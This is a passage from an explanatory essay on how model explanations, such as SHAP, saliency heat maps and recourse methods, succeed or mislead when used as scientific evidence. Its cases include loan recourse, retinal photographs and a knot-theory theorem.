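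Advisers also tend to assume that a feature matters only for the loan. But a person who needs better health insurance may have good reason to change jobs even if staying would help their application. A lender could take this into account only by learning much more about the applicant's life. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders would have to invade people's privacy to give advice that respects their choices.

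The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds in the same direction to every increase in a feature, and gives only a yes or a no. But lenders retrain their models regularly. A model may also favour two to four years in a job over five or more, so an applicant who waits too long passes the best point. Lenders set interest rates too, so advice that leads to an expensive loan may be useless to a borrower who wants only a cheap one. The lender chooses which loan outcome the advice is meant to achieve, and could choose the most profitable.

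### Recourse that aims at repayment

A method called causal recourse accounts for the effects that changing one feature has on others, such as the effect of a new job on length of employment. This deals with part of the first assumption, but the goal is still to get the applicant accepted. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) later changed the goal to improving the real outcome, which for a borrower would mean becoming more likely to repay.

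Their method searches for the cheapest action a for which

γ = P(Y = 1 | do(a), x)

reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. Here x is what the lender knows about the person and Y = 1 is the good outcome. Only actions on causes of the outcome can raise γ, so the method never recommends changing a mere symptom. For a hospital visitor whom a model has classed as a Covid risk, it could recommend vaccination. The other methods might recommend cough drops, which change the prediction but not the infection.

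An applicant also wants to be accepted, and König and colleagues prove that improvement makes this likely. Suppose the model accepts scores above t, and its average score for people who take the action equals γ. A rejected person scores at most t and an accepted person at most 1. If η is the share accepted, then γ ≤ (1 − η)t + η, and therefore

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, at least 90% of these people will be accepted.

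König and colleagues tested the methods in four settings with simulated outcomes. In the three where people could game the model, ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse improved the real outcome for almost nobody. In one of these, an employer used a model to predict programming skill, and both methods recommended only that applicants change their profiles on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for example by adding contributions. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. This advice was harder to follow, but other models trained on the same data usually accepted the people who followed it and often rejected those who followed the other methods' advice.

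These results show what happens when a model is easy to game, but not how often real lenders' models are. König and colleagues also gave their method the correct causal model. In practice, someone has to supply at least a diagram of what causes what, and the version of the method that uses only a diagram requires that there be no unmeasured confounders. A lender that could meet these conditions would already know much of what people hope to learn from an explanation.

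The difference between the goals matters more when many people follow the same advice. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives an example in which rejected applicants change a feature that is an effect of the outcome, not a cause, until they just qualify. When the lender retrains its model, that feature no longer helps to predict the outcome, so the new model doesn't use it. Applicants whose other risk factors are still unfavourable are then rejected again, even though they followed the advice. Without further assumptions, only improvement-focused recourse guarantees that this will not happen.

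Avasarala and colleagues instead adjust the model as well as the advice, retraining it repeatedly on applicants' expected responses until it stops changing. On two sets of credit data, one from 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan, the resulting models predicted better than a model that ignored those responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly. But the researchers computed the responses from an assumed causal diagram and generated the Taiwanese outcome scores with a model, so the experiments do not show how real borrowers would behave.

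Improvement is also the wrong goal for someone who thinks the decision was unjust. If a model rejects a person because of a spurious association with their country of origin, they need to know what the model used so that they can contest the decision. A faithful attribution serves that purpose better than advice on becoming a safer borrower.

### How often the explanations match the data

The mistakes in the renewal example are a practical danger because more than two in five of the business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed used explanations as evidence about the data. One paper they cite used SHAP to identify what drove hotel guests' satisfaction and then recommended actions to managers.

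To test how far such readings can go wrong, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each from formulas they chose. They varied the number of features, the correlation between features, and the number of curved and joint effects. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of model, kept the most accurate and explained it. They then scored the explanations on whether changing a feature moved its attribution in the same direction as the true outcome, and on whether they ranked the features' importance correctly.

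On average, both SHAP and LIME did well, with SHAP better at identifying the direction of a feature's effect. But explanations for some datasets were very poor. At worst, LIME got the direction right about half the time, no better than chance, and SHAP's importance rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true ones. Correlated features were the main data-related cause. Higher model accuracy helped but did not guarantee a good explanation. In one dataset, ten models had nearly the same accuracy, yet one feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

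Wang and colleagues suggest using such disagreement as a warning. Where several accurate models produced similar SHAP rankings, those rankings tended to be close to the truth (correlation 0.79). Agreement was much less informative about the direction of effects (0.33). The check is easy and worth making, but it would not have helped the subscription company. Accurate models trained without data on customers' need for the product would probably all associate discounts with fewer renewals.

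The tests were also easier for SHAP and LIME than most business data would be, because the outcome depended only on recorded features and random noise. Unmeasured confounders, which these experiments did not include, would add further errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. Senoner and colleagues used SHAP this way in the chip factory.

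### FADO: predicting the effects of interventions

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, try to skip the predictive model and estimate what would happen if somebody changed each feature. FADO stands for "Feature-wise Amortized Do-Operators". For each feature it estimates

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)],

where −1 and +1 mean one standard deviation below and above the feature's average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome puts the effects on a common scale.

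Flaxman and colleagues wrote a program that randomly generates causal models from 11 families, some of which include hidden confounders. For each causal model, the program produces a table of data and computes the true effect of setting each feature. A neural network with 14.2 million parameters then learns to predict those effects from the table alone. Once trained, the network can take a new table and estimate the effect of every feature at once.

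This can work because the shape of the data sometimes reveals the direction of cause and effect. Suppose Y equals X plus independent noise. If we predict Y from X with the best straight line, the errors are just the noise, which is unrelated to X. If we predict X from Y instead, the errors still depend on Y, unless both X and the noise follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, in which case the two directions look identical. When several causal models fit a table equally well, the ideal answer under FADO's training is an average of their effects, weighted by how common each model was in the training program. The answer then depends on the researchers' assumptions as well as on the data.

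The figures below are correlations between estimated and true effects on new simulated tables with five features. LiNGAM is an older method that infers causes by assuming straight-line effects and non-Gaussian noise.

| Type of data | FADO | SHAP | Double machine learning | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
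| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Hidden confounder | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

SHAP's low scores are unsurprising, since it measures something different. More surprisingly, the plain correlation between each feature and the outcome did at least as well as SHAP on every type of data. The comparison favoured FADO, because the test tables came from the same kinds of program as its training tables. It also put double machine learning at a disadvantage, because the researchers applied the method to every feature in turn, although it is meant for one chosen treatment with suitable controls.

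FADO did less well when Flaxman and colleagues added misleading columns to real data. They used data from a marketing experiment that randomly assigned customers to receive an e-mail or not and recorded who visited the company's website. They then added a column that was a noisy copy of the outcome. Changing the copy cannot make anyone visit the site, so its true effect is zero. SHAP ranked the copy as the most important feature. FADO also gave it a large effect, 1.03, and failed to detect the e-mail's real effect, which it estimated as −0.01. Flaxman and colleagues say FADO is more reliable for ranking features than for measuring the size of their effects.

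In 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. CausalPFN, a similar system designed for a single known treatment, reached 0.96. These trials involved real people, but they are an easy test of causal reasoning because random assignment removes confounding, so the simple difference between the groups is already the right answer. A harder test would give FADO records in which doctors or sales staff chose who received the treatment, then compare its estimates with a randomised trial of the same treatment in similar people.

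## Retinal photographs: turning heat maps into testable hypotheses

Attribution methods for images produce a saliency map, or heat map, that shows which pixels affected the prediction. Unlike the features in a table of customers or patients, pixels don't have names, so a person has to work out what about them mattered. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a good test of whether people can do this, because networks can detect something in them that eye doctors cannot.

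Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. On new patients, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. The work, published in a journal in 2018, surprised ophthalmologists, who knew of no way to tell a person's sex from such a photograph. When 26 of them later tried to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs, they were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Whereas Prescience had mostly weighed familiar signals better than anaesthetists did, these networks must have learned something ophthalmologists did not know.

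That something could still have been trivial. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, reported that guesses from people they worked with ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. They trained their own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9% of photographs, and used it to test one guess, that the network detects a patchwork of light receptors in the retina. Such a patchwork might arise because one of the two X chromosomes in each cell of most women's bodies is switched off at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so would have no patchwork, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of their photographs as female. It was therefore probably not relying on the patchwork.

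### How a gradient becomes a heat map

An image network computes a score for each class, here male and female. Write S for the score of one class and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The simplest saliency map is

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|,

which measures how fast the score changes when pixel i changes slightly. Because the network is a chain of simple operations, the chain rule of calculus gives the derivatives for all the pixels in one backward pass through the layers.

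A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss an input the network uses. Suppose the score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1. Changing either input slightly leaves the score at the cap, so both gradients are zero. Yet setting both inputs to 0 would lower the score to 0.

The main retinal study used a more elaborate method called Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies two maps together. The first, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer. By that stage the network has reduced the photograph to a coarse grid, and each of several hundred channels records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each cell. If Aᵏ is the grid for channel k, and αₖ is the average derivative of S with respect to the cells of that grid, the map is

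G = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

A cell in the Grad-CAM map gets a high value if it contains patterns that raise the score. This map is too coarse to show a blood vessel. The other map, guided backpropagation, adds detail by passing the gradient back to the pixels and setting negative values to zero at each step. Multiplying the two maps gives a sharp picture of the regions where Grad-CAM values are high.

### From heat maps to 14 hypotheses

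Poplin and colleagues showed 100 heat maps for each prediction to ophthalmologists, who found that the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so even a faithful map would not have described the network that scored 0.97. The maps also didn't show how the disc differed between men and women.

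Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used heat maps as a source of ideas to test. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on held-out photographs from one of its two sources and 0.73 on those from the other. Poplin and colleagues had used about 540 times as many images. An explanation of the network trained on fewer images could reveal only what a fairly weak model had learned.

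The heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. The maps looked much the same for men and women, so they suggested which regions mattered but not how those regions differed between the sexes. To look for differences, Delavari and colleagues used feature visualisation. A program adjusted a photograph's pixels step by step, once to raise the male score and once to raise the female score. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent disc with sharper edges, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

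The researchers turned these impressions into 14 statements that software could check by measuring photographs. Four predicted that the disc would be larger, brighter and sharper-edged in men, with a darker ring around it. Six predicted that vessels would cover more of the retina in men, either overall or in a particular region. One predicted that the vessel-free zone around the fovea would be larger in women. The last three predicted that men's vessel networks would have more branches, more junctions and a greater total length.

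### Which hypotheses survived

Delavari and colleagues tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 photographs that the network had never seen, then re-tested the nine that passed on another 400. The small first set screened out weak ideas with little work. The separate second set guarded against lucky results, since a hypothesis that passed by chance would pass again on the same photographs. The table gives the difference between men and women in standard deviations. The p-values are for the 400 photographs and are corrected for testing nine hypotheses at once.

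| Measurement | Difference in 100 photographs | Difference in 400 photographs | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Disc area | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Vessel coverage, upper quadrant near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
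| Vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Vessel coverage, lower quadrant near the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |

Five hypotheses survived, but every difference shrank in the larger set, and some vanished. Shrinkage is normal when hypotheses are chosen because they looked strongest in a small sample. However, the number of branches fell by more than chance would easily explain, so the two sets may have differed in some unnoticed way.

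Three of the five successes are close to being one finding, because a vessel network with more branches almost always has more junctions and a greater total length. The published p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Such tests are fair for hypotheses that named a direction in advance, but under two-sided tests only the p-values for the branches, the junctions and the ring would stay below 0.05. The 400 photographs came from 297 people, and two eyes of one person are not independent evidence, so all the results are somewhat weaker than they look.

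A possible medical explanation for the darker ring is mild irregularities near the disc, such as a crescent of pigment. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), a preprint of the study, reports that removing eyes with these irregularities reduced the difference from 0.24 to 0.20 standard deviations and raised the p-value to 0.053. The irregularities therefore seem to account for little of the difference, though the evidence for what remains is borderline.

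### How much of the network's accuracy they explain

The study did not calculate how well the five features predict sex together, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If a measurement has a normal distribution with the same spread in both sexes, and the averages differ by d standard deviations, then using it to rank people gives

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best single feature, the number of junctions, has d = 0.30 and an AUC of about 0.58.

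Features that are unrelated within each sex combine as d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …). Treating all five as unrelated gives d = 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65, which is probably too high because the vessel measurements overlap so much. Using only the junctions and the ring gives d = 0.39 and an AUC of 0.61. The five features together therefore give an AUC of roughly 0.61 to 0.65, against 0.73 for the network on photographs from the same hospital. Their advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, is between half and two thirds of that network's, but only a quarter to a third of that of the network that scored 0.97. The comparison is loose, because the hospital patients on whom the network scored 0.73 averaged 82 years old, and those in the 400 photographs averaged 43.

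Ophthalmologists have done better with measurements they chose themselves. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sum of 42 measurements, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the disc and the colours around it. These were chosen using medical knowledge rather than a heat map. The formula reached an AUC of about 0.80 on 1,653 eyes from the Japanese island of Kumejima. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that it may not fully capture the differences between the sexes, and much of what the best network learned has still not been identified.

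### Teaching people to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues then taught the surviving features to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In about 15 minutes of training, participants watched a short illustrated presentation and worked through 50 practice pairs, seeing the right answer after each one. In a test without feedback, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and the other group's from 52.0% to 66.2%.

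Each test pair contained one man's eye and one woman's, so the share of correct answers is an AUC, as defined for the networks. People therefore reached about 0.66, similar to the small network's 0.66 and 0.73. In fifteen minutes of training, they had learned to do something that ophthalmologists had not learned in years of practice.

It is less clear that the five features caused the improvement. Participants might have picked up other cues from the 50 practice pairs, and no group practised without the presentation. An earlier experiment by Dieck and colleagues allows a partial comparison. They had concluded that the angle between certain vessels was a useful sign, and built an online quiz with a tutorial on it, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 participants averaged 54%. They judged single photographs, which is harder than choosing from a pair, but 66%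 on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, still well above 54%. Practice alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although the people and the photographs differed between the studies.

Ophthalmologists did no better than novices in either experiment. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, which once seemed to require years of experience. In that research, novices performed as well as professionals once they were told which feature to look at. The retinal study needed expertise at an earlier stage, when an ophthalmologist selected healthy eyes and supervised the outlining of the disc.

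In *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, a news article from the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, the study's leader, Ipek Oruc, attributes the remaining errors to undiscovered differences. That is likely, given how much better the large networks perform. But people may also be unable to judge a slight difference in brightness by eye, even when they know about it. No later training study appears to have distinguished between these explanations.

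### Randomised networks and planted features

The retinal researchers assumed that the heat maps depended on what the network had learned about sex. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for such assumptions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change drastically. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the upper layers became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no learning.

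This is a serious problem for the retinal heat maps, which came from Guided Grad-CAM. The vessels and the rim of the disc are among the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph, so a map might highlight them even if the network had learned nothing about sex. Delavari and colleagues could have checked this, because they also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. They report that its accuracy was no better than chance, but do not compare its heat maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

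The randomisation test can show that a map ignores the network, but a map that passes can still be wrong. To check whether a map is right, researchers need to know which features the network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) ensured this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They changed the labels of photographs so that the original content no longer predicted them well, then added a feature, such as a watermark, that did. A network that predicts the new labels accurately must be using the added feature. Popular attribution methods often missed it, and some did barely better than assigning importance at random.

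The researchers in that experiment knew what they had planted, whereas a scientist hoping for a discovery does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using networks trained to rely on planted signals. The explanations were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user did not know the signal beforehand, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. They could also make a network appear to rely on a spurious signal when it did not.

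### The watermark experiment

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what drives the maps, if not the network's learning. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to which animal was shown. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions.

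| Average AUC | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with confounded watermarks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Trained with balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Trained without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. Their AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped indicating the class, while the balanced networks' AUC did not change.

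Clark and colleagues then explained the predictions with five methods: deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a prediction among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. They ran each test photograph with and without the watermark, and computed

R = average importance in the watermark's area / average importance in the whole image.

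R was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one, whichever version the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in R, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave them the most importance. An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

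In a further test, the researchers reversed the colour code, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 lightest. The photographs contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate. Yet with Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. This is probably because these methods in effect multiply a pixel's value by the network's sensitivity to it, and so assign little importance to pixels coded near 0. As with SHAP values for tables, the result depends on a baseline unrelated to the question.

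Some of the highlighting was legitimate, because an unfamiliar watermark can change a network's output, and a faithful map should then give it some importance. The networks trained without watermarks did lose accuracy when one appeared mostly on dogs. The more serious problem is that a person could hardly have used the maps to tell the confounded networks, which depended heavily on the watermark, from the balanced networks, which did not. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. They tested one common type of network with the methods' default settings and ignored the sign of the attributions, so other choices might reveal more of what a network has learned.

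### What testing on new photographs protects against

The watermark study did not include Guided Grad-CAM, but deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, and the randomisation test had already cast doubt on Guided Grad-CAM. The retinal heat maps are therefore weak evidence that the network used the disc and the vessels. The direction of the hypotheses came from separate evidence, the altered "male" and "female" photographs, which were made with a different method that neither study tested.

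The five surviving differences do not depend on either kind of picture being faithful, because software measured them in photographs that were not used to train the network or choose the hypotheses. A misleading map would have led the researchers to test a bad idea, which they would probably have rejected after taking the measurements, as they did nine of the 14 hypotheses. Mathematicians have a stronger safeguard, because they can prove what an attribution suggests.

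New photographs cannot show that the network uses a feature, however. The preprint argues that the network must use the differences because the hypotheses came from the network alone, but this does not follow if the maps highlight whatever stands out. One could test this by changing the feature, for example by lightening the ring around the disc in a man's photograph, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Dieck and colleagues similarly covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of them. This is better evidence that the area matters, though the grey square could itself affect the prediction because it is an unfamiliar object.

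The tests also cannot recover a feature that nobody thought to measure. If heat maps favour conspicuous structures, researchers who follow them will tend to miss faint or diffuse ones. The fovea may be an example. It was the least prominent of the three areas in the heat maps, and the hypothesis about its vessel-free zone failed. But Korot, Pontikos and Liu found that their network was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes and 69.4% accurate on eyes with disease at the fovea, which suggests that it relied on some feature of the fovea.

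Finally, a difference can hold up in new photographs and still have a misleading cause. All 500 photographs used to test the hypotheses came from one Vancouver hospital, whose data did not include ethnicity. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) shows why the source matters. Its method, which generates altered images to reveal what a network responds to, linked male sex to more visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, but earlier studies had found the reverse. A panel of experts suspected that the men and women in that dataset differed in short-sightedness or eye pigmentation. Eye length could have a similar effect, since more masculine-looking eyes in the Kumejima data tended to be longer in both sexes. Repeating the measurements at other hospitals, with eye length and ethnicity recorded, would help to separate these causes.

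The same laboratory has since used heat maps without the protective step. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell the sex of patients with diabetic eye disease, using 2,967 photographs matched for age, ethnicity and severity. The maps highlighted the central retina in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. Salience alone does not easily explain this contrast, because the disc stands out in both sexes. The researchers suggest, as a hypothesis that needs further research, that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the central retina, and men at greater risk of the advanced form of the disease in which new vessels grow. Doctors already diagnose both conditions, so comparing how often each occurs in men and women with diabetes could test the hypothesis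 without a heat map.

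## Knot theory: an attribution that led to a theorem

Mathematicians can check a hint from an attribution more conclusively than the retinal researchers could, because a proof covers every case. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues used gradients from a neural network to look for a connection between two branches of knot theory, then proved that one exists. The team included mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

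### The signature and the geometry of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if someone could turn one into the other without cutting the string. Mathematicians tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that stay the same however the string moves.

The signature is an algebraic invariant. To compute it, a mathematician takes a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a bent loop of wire, and draws a set of loops on it. The mathematician then records in a matrix how many times the loops wind around one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of a symmetric version of this matrix, minus the number of negative ones. For a knot it is always an even number, such as 0 or −8.

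Other invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a curved geometry called hyperbolic. The knot determines that geometry completely, so the volume of the space is an invariant.

Three more measurements come from a tube around the knot, widened until it touches itself. The longitude is a curve that runs once along the tube's length, and the meridian is a curve that goes once around it. Cutting the tube's surface along both curves and flattening it gives a parallelogram. The longitude becomes the base, with length λ, and the meridian becomes the other side, which leans a units to the right and rises b units. Mathematicians write that side as the complex number μ = a + bi.

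### From many measurements to three

Davies and colleagues suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to its algebraic invariants. They chose to predict the signature because it is a whole number and easy to compute, even for large knots. Their data included all 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. The network received about a dozen geometric measurements of each knot. It predicted the signature correctly for 78% of held-out knots, against a baseline of 25%. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error.

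To find out which measurements mattered, the researchers computed how fast the network's error changed with each one, much as in the simplest heat maps. They then averaged the size of this gradient over all the knots. The measurements λ, a and b had the largest averages. A new network trained on only those three did as well as the first.

The second network is better evidence than the gradients, because it directly tests whether the three measurements are enough. If the attribution had been misleading, accuracy would probably have fallen.

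### The natural slope

The attribution did not show how to combine the three measurements. The mathematicians worked that out themselves, by defining a new quantity called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²),

where Re means the real part. It measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, which has a slope of 0. Someone who sets off from the meridian at right angles and follows the tube will eventually meet the meridian again. They will have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope.

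Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, the paper that contains the proof, give the example of the stevedore knot, where λ = 3.928, a = 0.724 and b = 1.016:

slope = 3.928 × 0.724 / (0.724² + 1.016²) ≈ 1.83.

The slope is usually close to twice the signature. The stevedore knot's slope is 1.83, and halving that and rounding to the nearest even number gives 0, the correct signature. For another example in the paper, the slope is −18.6 and the same rule gives −10, but the signature is −8. A straight-line model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so one readable formula did as well as the original network with all its inputs.

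### The false conjecture and the corrected theorem

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, σ, could grow only in line with the volume:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ · volume + c₂,

with the same two constants for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported this. The researchers then generated about 36,000 knots of a special kind, made from repeatedly twisted strands, to try to disprove it, and found counterexamples.

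The proof paper explains why the conjecture fails. A counterexample can be built by giving q full twists to three strands of a suitable knot that run in the same direction. For large q, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q. The gap between them therefore grows roughly in proportion to q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so the conjecture fails for any choice of constants. Such heavily twisted knots are unusual, so more random samples might only have added to the evidence for a false statement.

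Heavy twisting creates a very short closed path in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius detects such paths, because it is roughly half the length of the shortest loop that cannot shrink to a point. It had also been among the next most important inputs in the attribution. The corrected theorem is

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³,

where c is again the same for every hyperbolic knot. The largest value of c that any computed example required was 0.234, and the mathematicians conjecture that 0.3 is always enough. The injectivity radius is rarely very small, so the bound is usually informative.

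The cube of the injectivity radius r comes from the proof, in which the mathematicians place points throughout the space at distances from each other proportional to r. Each point has its own small ball, whose volume is at least a constant times r³, so the number of points is at most a constant times the volume of the space divided by r³. They use the points to divide the space into tetrahedra, whose number has a similar limit. Next they build a surface that has the knot as its edge and crosses each tetrahedron at most once, which limits the surface's complexity. A 1978 theorem by Gordon and Litherland then gives the signature as half the even number nearest the slope, plus a correction that the surface's complexity limits.

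A second pattern also proved false. In the early plots, whenever the signature was large compared with the square root of the volume, it seemed to have the same sign as the slope. The mathematicians later constructed knots with a slope of about 4q and a signature of about −2q, so the signs differ. They now conjecture only that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of crossings grows.

### Why mathematics suits this method

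The attribution helped the mathematicians decide which measurements to focus on. They already thought the geometry and the signature might be related, and they had chosen which measurements to compute. They also supplied the slope, the counterexamples, the corrected statement and the proof.

Several problems from the medical and business cases do not arise here. Software computes a knot's measurements from the knot itself, so they do not depend on someone recording them, as a hospital's data on asthma do. The calculation of the injectivity radius still failed for about 3% to 8% of knots, depending on the dataset. Nobody handles a knot differently because of its signature, so there is no treatment history. The mathematicians also did not need to separate association from cause, because they wanted to know how two quantities are related, not what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

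A proof's validity does not depend on where the idea came from. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses the knot theorem to illustrate this distinction between discovering a claim and justifying it. The theorem would hold even if the network were completely opaque and its attribution wrong. A bad attribution could have wasted the mathematicians' time or led them to miss a better result, but it could not have made a false statement provable.

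The proof confirms a fact about knots but does not show that the network computes anything like the slope. Davies and colleagues also note that the method requires large datasets and patterns that are visible in cases small enough to compute, and that some functions may be hard for a network to learn.

### Davis's criticism

*Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result so far from applying machine learning to knots. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already argued, in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), that the network deserved little of the credit. He divides the project into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two, which established that the signature was predictable and that three measurements were enough to predict it. He argues that conventional statistics or a simpler learning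 method would have suited the problem better than a network with 200,000 parameters, because the problem had about a dozen inputs, millions of examples and a simple formula.

He also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". In his view, people grasp a concept intuitively by connecting it to something familiar, such as space or motion. Being told that certain inputs predict the answer 78% of the time helps them decide what to study, but it does not give them that kind of understanding.

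The researchers do not appear to have replied directly, and their own account partly supports Davis. The proof paper describes initial scatter plots comparing pairs of invariants, in which the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and a. Such plots do not require a neural network, although the paper also credits machine learning with revealing the relationship.

However, simple correlations would probably have missed the other two measurements, λ and b. Mirroring a knot reverses the signs of a and the signature but leaves λ and b unchanged. In a collection that includes both versions of each knot, λ and b therefore have no correlation with the signature, although the slope depends on both. Finding all three measurements requires a method that accounts for how inputs act together.

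Such a method need not involve gradients. Duede points out that the researchers could have searched combinations of inputs for the most predictive ones, so the attribution only saved computing time. A later version of the data has 17 inputs, which gives 680 possible sets of three, a manageable search if each model is small.

### Smaller networks and automatic formulas

Later work showed that the models could be very small. *KAN* (2024) introduced a network that learns a curve for each connection, which people can plot to see which inputs matter. A version with about 200 parameters predicted the signature more accurately than DeepMind's network. The paper also reports that a laboratory at Georgia Tech reached 80% accuracy with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters.

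| Model | Measurements used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's network | All | 78% |
| DeepMind's network, retrained | λ, a and b | About the same |
| Straight line | Slope | 78% |
| KAN, about 200 parameters | All | 81.6% |
| KAN, retrained | λ, a and b | 78.2% |
| Slope formula, as tested in *KAN* | Slope | 83.1% |

*CVKAN* (2025) used a complex-valued version of the network and again found that the meridian and longitude were the most relevant inputs. In its tests, an ordinary KAN with 527 parameters reached about 83.5%. These results support Davis's view that the original network was much larger than the problem required, though even the small networks are more flexible than a straight line.

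The choice of the three inputs was more stable than their ranking. According to *KAN*, DeepMind's gradients put b first, while the new network put a first. When the researchers trained models on one measurement at a time, a gave 65.0% accuracy and b only 43.8%. Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in each input, so they need not rank inputs by how well each one predicts the answer alone. The mathematicians' formula needed all three measurements, so the order did not matter.

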